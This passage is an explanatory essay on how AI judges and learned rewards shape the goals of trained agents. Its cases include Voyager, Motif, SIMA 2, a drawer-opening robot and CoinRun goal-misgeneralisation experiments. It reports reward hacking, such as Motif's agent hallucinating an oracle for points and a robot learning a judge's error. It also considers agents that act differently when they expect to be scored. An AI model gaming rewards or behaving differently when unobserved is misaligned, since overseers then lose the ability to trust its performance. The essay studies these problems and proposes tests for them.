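Re-rendering works only for training in a simulator, and the program has to identify the objects that the instruction names. It also hides side effects from the judge. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the middle drawer, the new images show the vase upright, and the attempt gets the same reward as a careful one. Removing the undeserved credit was enough to fix the wrong-drawer problem, but discouraging damage would require a separate penalty in the reward.

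### Behaviour that isn't there yet

The rule only reweights what the policy already does. Training that changes the whole network also creates new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues describe the rule as a first approximation for such training. In the drawer experiments they analysed, it predicted the direction of every significant change, but not always the size. For Robometer and the first starting policy, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. For the classifier, it predicted 33.3 points of extra success, about twice what training achieved. The rule couldn't have predicted these sizes before training, because the researchers chose β to match the increase in reward that training had reached.

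If an outcome's old share is zero, its new share is also zero, whatever its reward. Motif's agent in NetHack learned to hallucinate an oracle through a long series of steps that an untrained policy would practically never complete, so applying the check to the untrained policy's games would have turned up nothing to label. The check also covers only failures that somebody has defined in advance, such as the wrong drawer in the drawer experiments.

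Repeating the check during training would help catch behaviour that appears late. Gupta and Joshi recommend a similar practice for language models, measuring the judge's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

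## Where the goal sits once training is over

Luo and colleagues ran their drawer policies on a real robot arm with fixed weights and no rewards from Robometer. The policies trained on Robometer still opened the wrong drawer in about a quarter of trials, because the judge's error had become part of the network during training. Voyager changes no network weights, and its goal is still a sentence in a prompt. The table compares these two cases with the other three.

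| | Voyager | Eureka | Motif | SIMA 2 | Drawer robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the goal | Designers, in a prompt; GPT-4 picks each task | Benchmark designers, in a sentence and the formula F | Researchers, in a sentence to Llama | Researchers, in the prompts of the task setter and judge; later the user | Researchers, in the instruction Robometer receives |
| What the judge sees | A text list of the player's state | The simulator's variables (F is the judge) | Two game messages | A video | Eight video frames |
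| What it outputs | True or false, plus advice | A number | The better message | A score from 0 to 100 | A probability of success |
| What changes | The prompt's context and the stored programs | The reward code, then a policy's weights | A reward model, then a policy's weights | The policy's weights | The policy's weights |
| Does the behaviour survive without the judge? | The programs do, but something has to call them | Yes | Yes | Yes, when a user gives instructions | Yes |
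| Error passed on | A bug in a stored program | A gait that people liked less | Hallucinating the oracle | Not measured | Opening the wrong drawer |

Of these errors, only the drawer robot's is a measured case of a model's bad scores being trained into a policy's weights. The errors in Eureka and Motif came from checks that people wrote. In Voyager, a faulty program entered the library, but the judge was probably right about the attempt that put it there.

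### Three meanings of "the goal moved into the policy"

Suppose the wood-gathering agent described earlier has finished training. The claim that the judge's goal has moved into the agent could mean that the agent gathers wood while the judge scores it, or that it keeps gathering wood after the designers switch the judge off. It could also mean that if someone cuts down every tree on the map, the agent looks for wood elsewhere, perhaps by taking apart a fence, although training never rewarded that.

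Good behavior by the judge's standard is the easiest of these to show. SIMA 2's rising scores in ASKA are evidence of that but of little more, because the judge that scored the agent also supplied its training signal.

There is also good evidence that trained policies carry out a standard on their own. The policies from Eureka and Motif act without a judge, and so did the SIMA 2 agent that built a shelter. The drawer robots show that the standard's faults persist too, including some that a success rate misses. Luo and colleagues counted a simulated attempt as a success if it pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, whether or not the middle drawer also opened. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer by 15.7 percentage points. Of those points, 10.9 were failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and the other five or so were successes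 in which it opened both.

Pursuing a goal by new means is much rarer in these cases, and the best examples come from language models that still have the goal in their prompts. After a failure, Voyager's code writer tries a different program. In a demonstration by the SIMA Team, a separate Gemini Pro model received a diagram of how to build a campfire and sent SIMA 2 one instruction at a time. On each call, Gemini Pro also wrote a summary to use in the next one. SIMA 2 collected wood and stone, opened the build menu and placed the campfire. The plan for the campfire was in Gemini Pro's prompt and summaries, not in SIMA 2's weights.

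Only SIMA 2 is harder to classify. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this was the red house and walked there. It also chopped down a tree when instructed with an axe emoji and a tree emoji. So SIMA 2 can reach a goal that a user has just stated in unfamiliar terms. But this ability comes from Gemini's general training, and SIMA 2 had it before the self-improvement stage began.

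SIMA 2 also has some standard of its own for when a task is done. Its training examples include moments when the player does nothing after completing a task, and some of the team's tests limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. This standard came from human play that Gemini Pro annotated, so it also predates the judge's scores.

Motif's agent found its hallucination trick during training, when it still received 50 points for every hallucinated oracle. The trick shows how far a search can go during training, but not that the finished agent would look for another way if the trick stopped working.

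### Why a reward need not become a goal

People often describe reinforcement learning in terms of the agent's goal. Dharna and colleagues, for example, define it as an agent learning to maximise a numerical reward signal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target" that this describes the trained agent poorly.

In the update rule that Ghasemipour and colleagues used for their robot arms, the reward determines how far training shifts the probability of an action. The policy receives camera images and an instruction, but never the reward. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, which need not include any representation of the reward or the judge. If all the logs in training lie beside a river, going to the river gets the same reward as going to the logs, so selecting for reward selects for both equally.

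The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts this argument with a reply by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Both could be right about different systems. Some agents estimate the reward of each option when they act, as Sudhakar and colleagues' robot does with its critic. That robot aims at the judge's score, but only while the judge is running. The trained policies in the table don't choose their actions this way.

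Turner's argument is also strongest for networks trained from scratch. A NetHack policy that begins with random weights has no concept of reward for training to strengthen. SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that was very likely trained on a good deal of text about rewards, scores and the training of AI systems, so it is at least capable of reasoning about the judge.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments with simple games show that a trained agent can end up with the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall.

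When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what it was rewarded for.

The success rate can disguise the problem as partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, but the baseline for getting it in passing was 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it also ran straight past coins.

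Running right and reaching the end wall are also different goals. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. During training, a second network, the critic, had learned to estimate the reward still to come. It gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they trained together on the same correct reward.

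In another experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its designers could have said in words that they meant the line, but the agent received only rewards, which fitted "yellow things" just as well. A judge that turns a sentence into a score also gives the policy only a reward, unless the policy receives the sentence too, as SIMA 2 does.

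A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

Judges can build this kind of mistake into the reward itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Motif's reward does this by design. It rewards opening doors because doors tend to lead to new parts of the dungeon, and Klissarov and colleagues count this as a strength because it brings the reward closer to an estimate of future success. This speeds up learning,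 but the policy has been rewarded for the act of opening doors and may keep opening them in a dungeon where they lead nowhere.

The drawer robot scores well on Robometer and fails only by the standard of the people who wanted the middle drawer open, whereas the CoinRun agent does badly by its own reward once the coin moves. A perfect judge would have prevented the wrong-drawer failures but not the CoinRun agent's, because CoinRun's reward was already equivalent to a perfect judge.

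Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide whether running right counts as a goal at all. They calculate how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. They compare this with how likely the path would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that serves no goal, averaged over the possible rules. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The method needs a list of every possible goal, which is easy to make when each goal is a square on a grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

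### Training in many settings

The opposing view is that training can produce an agent that seeks the intended outcome if it rewards that outcome in enough different situations. CoinRun also supports this view. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. This change to training was surprisingly small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about half the time, it loses reward in only about one training level in 100. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level.

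Varying the goal's position worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in increasingly large areas around the top right corner, and the agent relied on the location until the area was quite large.

A training method can also look for situations that expose a substitute goal. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the policy gets. Suppose the coin has moved in one level out of 1,000. A policy that ignores the move lowers its average reward by at most 0.1%, which training might never correct. But its regret in that level can equal the full reward, so a method that keeps training on the levels with the highest regret would return to it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises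 average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly varied levels, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

A vision-language judge makes it easier to train in varied settings, because it can score attempts where nobody has written a check. The reward still has to track the intended goal in unusual settings. CoinRun rewards the agent for reaching the coin, wherever it is. If a judge instead approved any video that ended with the agent standing by the last wall, it would also approve in levels where the coin had moved, and more variety would only reinforce running to the wall. Robometer makes this kind of mistake with drawers.

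### Goals left over from earlier training

Most policies that learn from a judge have already learned from something else. SIMA 2 trained on recorded human play, then on tasks that a program could check, and only then on Gemini's scores. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such a sequence affects an agent's goals in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. Afterwards, the researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

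The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although they had not been trained on what to do in that situation. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, which was higher if the agent reached that object more often. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents with something like goals, rather than a collection of unrelated reactions. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

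Values from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. Brown and Young explain this with a small model. Each feature, such as red or cross, has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a target value. In the simplest version, where all features count equally, each of the object's two features changes like this:

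new value = old value + (target − the object's current value) / 2

The table works through an example with an invented target of 4.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

After the second stage, the agent would still choose the red cross over the black one about 73% of the time (odds of e⁵ to e⁴), although only the black cross had earned reward recently. The agent already valued the cross shape, so it learned less value for "black". If the two stages were reversed, the agent would favour the black cross.

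The full model also estimates how much each feature counts and how much training on one feature affects the others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order matters less than the example suggests. The experiments used small image networks, a single training run per sequence and at most two stages.

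If something similar holds for larger agents, a judge's standard adds to whatever the agent had already learned to pursue. The drawer policies are consistent with this, since Robometer's scores made an existing habit more common.

### Goals by design or by default

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether machine learning produces goal-directed agents by default. One side expects it to, because training favours whatever gets high reward in many situations, and a general goal does that more simply than a long list of habits. The other side holds that systems pursue goals when people build them to.

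*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supports the first view. It argues that seeking reward is a natural result of training because it is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means. It argues the same for several related motives, which it groups together as fitness-seeking. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, adds that training in diverse environments may favour patterns that are useful in all of them, such as thinking about what earns reward. This only works if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to the others.

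This complicates the case for variety. Moving the coin around teaches an agent to go for the coin because the coin is the one thing all the rewarded attempts share. In SIMA 2's self-improvement, the agent gathers berries, opens menus and puts out fires, and the successful attempts share a score of at least 50 from Gemini. The more varied the tasks one judge scores, the more an agent could gain from learning what that judge approves in general. Nothing the SIMA Team reports suggests that SIMA 2 reasons this way, but its scores wouldn't reveal it. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how training selects for motives, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it. The post also notes that its model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

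The five cases give the second view considerable support. In each, people chose the overall goal. Voyager explores because its prompt calls for diverse discoveries, and Motif's agent pursues gold or monsters depending on a sentence a researcher wrote. The goal of playing Minecraft or NetHack didn't come from GPT-4 or Llama. Competent play didn't come by default either, since ordinary Gemini models failed almost all of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games.

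But people can now set the overall goal in one sentence, and the steps after it need less and less human attention. In SIMA 2's self-improvement, Gemini both set the tasks and scored the attempts, and training put the resulting habits into the agent's weights. The SIMA Team presents this as a step towards agents that could invent and learn new tasks endlessly. The evidence that people design in the goals is real, but it applies only to the overall goal. Nobody reviews each of the smaller goals that training reinforces, and an automatic loop can reinforce a great many of them.

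### Tests that would separate the readings

The simplest test is to remove the judge, as researchers did with the drawer robots. This shows whether the behaviour is in the weights, but not whether it is a habit or a goal, because either would persist. The test would be more informative with an agent that reads instructions. Researchers could tell SIMA 2 before some attempts that nobody will score them, and compare its play with attempts where it expects a score. An agent that simply plays the game should behave the same either way, while one that works for the judge's approval might not.

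Changing the instruction shows whether an agent still takes its goal from what the user says. For example, after SIMA 2 has practised "Extinguish the campfire" many times with Gemini scoring its attempts, someone could ask it to stand next to a campfire and leave it burning. If it puts the fire out, practice has tied that action to the sight of a campfire. The drawer policies can't be tested this way because they act only on what they currently observe, and only Robometer received the instruction about the middle drawer.

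The most direct test of whether an agent will pursue a goal by new means is to block its usual method. For example, Motif's agent for the oracle task could play a version of NetHack without yellow molds or other sources of hallucination. An agent seeking the oracle would have to go down the dungeon, while one that had only learned the hallucination trick would probably stay on the first level until it died.

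The easiest test would use robots that have already been trained. When the red target cube was in the second position, training on Robometer produced a robot that stacked it more than 80% of the time. But Robometer favoured that position anyway, and the same training with the decoy there produced a robot that mostly stacked the decoy. The successful robot has therefore probably learned to stack whichever cube is in the second position, and swapping the cubes after training would show whether it has instead learned to stack the red one.
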